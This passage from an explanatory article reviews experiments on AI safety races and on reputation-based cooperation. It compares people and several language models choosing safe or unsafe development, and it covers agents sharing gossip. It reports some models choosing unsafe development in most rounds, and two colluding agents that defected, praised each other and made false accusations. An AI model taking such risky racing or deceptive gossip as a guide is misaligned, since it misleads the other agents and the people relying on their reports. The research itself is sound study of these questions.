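As noted earlier, each round on its own is a deadlock, but mutual safety is worth more over the whole race once the maximum risk p exceeds about 13%. Two always-safe players expect 59 points each (half the prize plus 1 per round), and two always-unsafe players expect 68(1 − p). An always-unsafe player facing an always-safe one expects 121.6(1 − p), and the safe player gets 5.4. If players can choose only between these two plans, the maximum risk determines the game:

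| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

None of the three treatments is a prisoner's dilemma in this sense. At 60%, safety is the better plan only if a player is at least about 68% confident that the rival will be safe, while at 90% the player needs only 3% confidence. Theory therefore predicts much safer behaviour at 90% than at 60%.

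Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and neither held up. They predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 56% of the time in both treatments. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but these attitudes did not predict it. People made unsafe choices more often, 64% of the time, in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later.

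One reason may be that a little unsafe play carries little risk. Against an always-safe rival in a nine-round race, one unsafe choice is enough to win, and the chance of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum chance is 90%. That plan is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Participants also played only one race, and in ordinary dilemmas people respond weakly to incentives in their first game.

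The main positive findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, which the researchers designed after seeing how people played. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round. Its coefficient was 0.832 in a logistic regression that also included the participant's own last choice, the gap between the companies and the participant's opening choice. This coefficient means that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times higher after the rival chose unsafely, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%.

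Some of this apparent retaliation may reflect differences between pairs, since two people who both like risk will often make unsafe choices after each other. With a separate baseline for each pair, the regression coefficient after a participant's own safe choice was 0.28 (p = 0.057), compared with 0.607 in the corresponding model without pair baselines.

The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it holds only for choices made just after a round in which both players were safe. In that situation, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. After a participant had been unsafe against a safe rival, the coefficient was about +0.17. Averaged over all situations, being ahead had a small positive coefficient that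 was indistinguishable from zero.

An evolutionary model with four rules can reproduce the overall pattern, but only if players adopt each other's rules almost at random. The fourth rule starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong selection, the model predicts unsafe play 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%. The best fit uses β = 0.01, at which a player has only a 52.5% chance of adopting the rule of someone who earns 10 more. The fit therefore gives little evidence that people used the rules that earned more.

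Because risk is private, participants can also protect their earnings by staying behind a rival, which wouldn't work for developers facing a shared disaster. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival is always unsafe. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, avoids any setback and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner expects only 11.8. If the winner's setback also wiped out the follower's earnings, following would be worth about 1.7 points, compared with 6.8 for being unsafe from the start. The experiment may therefore understate the pressure to race when disaster is shared, although it also leaves out any concern about harming others.

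### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* ran the same race with seven language models. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people.

The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices. The figures for people leave out the opening round.

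| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| Evolutionary model with strong selection | 99 | 98 | 2 |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the maximum risk, choosing the unsafe action in almost every round when the risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. In both cases, its play was close to the better of the two fixed plans, always safe or always unsafe, for a pair of identical players.

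GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to people's average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers grouped 760 records of play by people and models into eleven common patterns. People's records fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. In a predictive model of unsafe play, the rival's last choice had 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices were more closely related to the gap between the companies.

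The wording of the prompt affected models much more than measured attitudes to risk affected people. When the prompt described a company's executive as highly willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company delegated such decisions to a language model, its instructions might therefore influence them more than the payoffs would.

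Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with more than two companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These figures don't isolate the effect of adding rivals, because the companies share a fixed benefit in each round, so adding companies also changes the payoffs. With five companies, each loses 0.2 per round, excluding the prize, if all develop safely, and earns 0.8 if all develop unsafely.

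It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a choice would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. A model like this can make plausible choices even if it can't work out their consequences, so its behaviour is poor evidence for or against a theory of strategic play.

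### Testing monitoring itself

The race experiments give all players a perfect record of past choices. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead varies what language models can learn about each other. In each round, one agent can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't repay or punish the donor, and cooperation has to depend on other agents learning how the donor behaved.

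If only the donor and recipient see the donor's choice, never giving is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If everyone sees it, giving can last when δ is at least c/b, the same ratio as in the earlier gift example. The same condition is enough if only those two see the choice but the recipient can send everyone a message about it. Never giving is still an equilibrium in that case, because agents may ignore the messages.

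Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models with and without these messages, which they call gossip. Without gossip, six models never gave, and the other two did so in 8% and 36% of rounds. With gossip, the models' giving rates ranged from 60% to 100% of rounds. When the game had a known last round, models designed for step-by-step reasoning mostly did not give even with gossip, as theory predicts, while some ordinary chat models gave anyway. Raising δ generally increased giving, especially among the reasoning models.

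Replacing gossip with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told what the numbers meant, and even then several models did worse than with gossip. A yes-or-no report on whether a developer had kept a rule might likewise work better if developers agreed in advance what counts as a breach. When two agents always defected, and praised each other and made false accusations in their gossip, most models still earned more than those two.

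The main experiments only compare gossip with no gossip, so they don't measure how much cooperation is lost when agents rely on gossip instead of a complete public record. They probably overstate how much gossip would increase cooperation among AI developers, because a few large companies that interact repeatedly can punish one another directly, which the experiments rule out.

### From participants to companies

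In the race between people, the prize was £2 and the total bonus was capped at £5. Participants decided alone, with two minutes for each choice, and answered to nobody. An AI company has a board that can overrule its chief executive, investors who may leave if it falls behind, and staff who may leave if it takes too many risks. With billions at stake, a company might analyse the danger more carefully or find a pause harder to afford. None of these experiments makes players answer to anyone, or varies the stakes enough to show which effect is stronger.

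Unlike executives, participants also couldn't talk to their rivals. Talking could help companies settle on pacing if they are in a stag hunt, but would help less in a prisoner's dilemma.

Laboratory cooperation also depends heavily on practice. Participants learned to respond to δ over many complete games, whereas AI developers may get only one race. If developers behave like people in their first game, even a δ well above the critical value may do little to make them cooperate. Unlike strangers in a laboratory, they can practise on smaller matters first, such as exchanging safety findings, and learn how their rivals respond before they have to rely on those rivals to show restraint.
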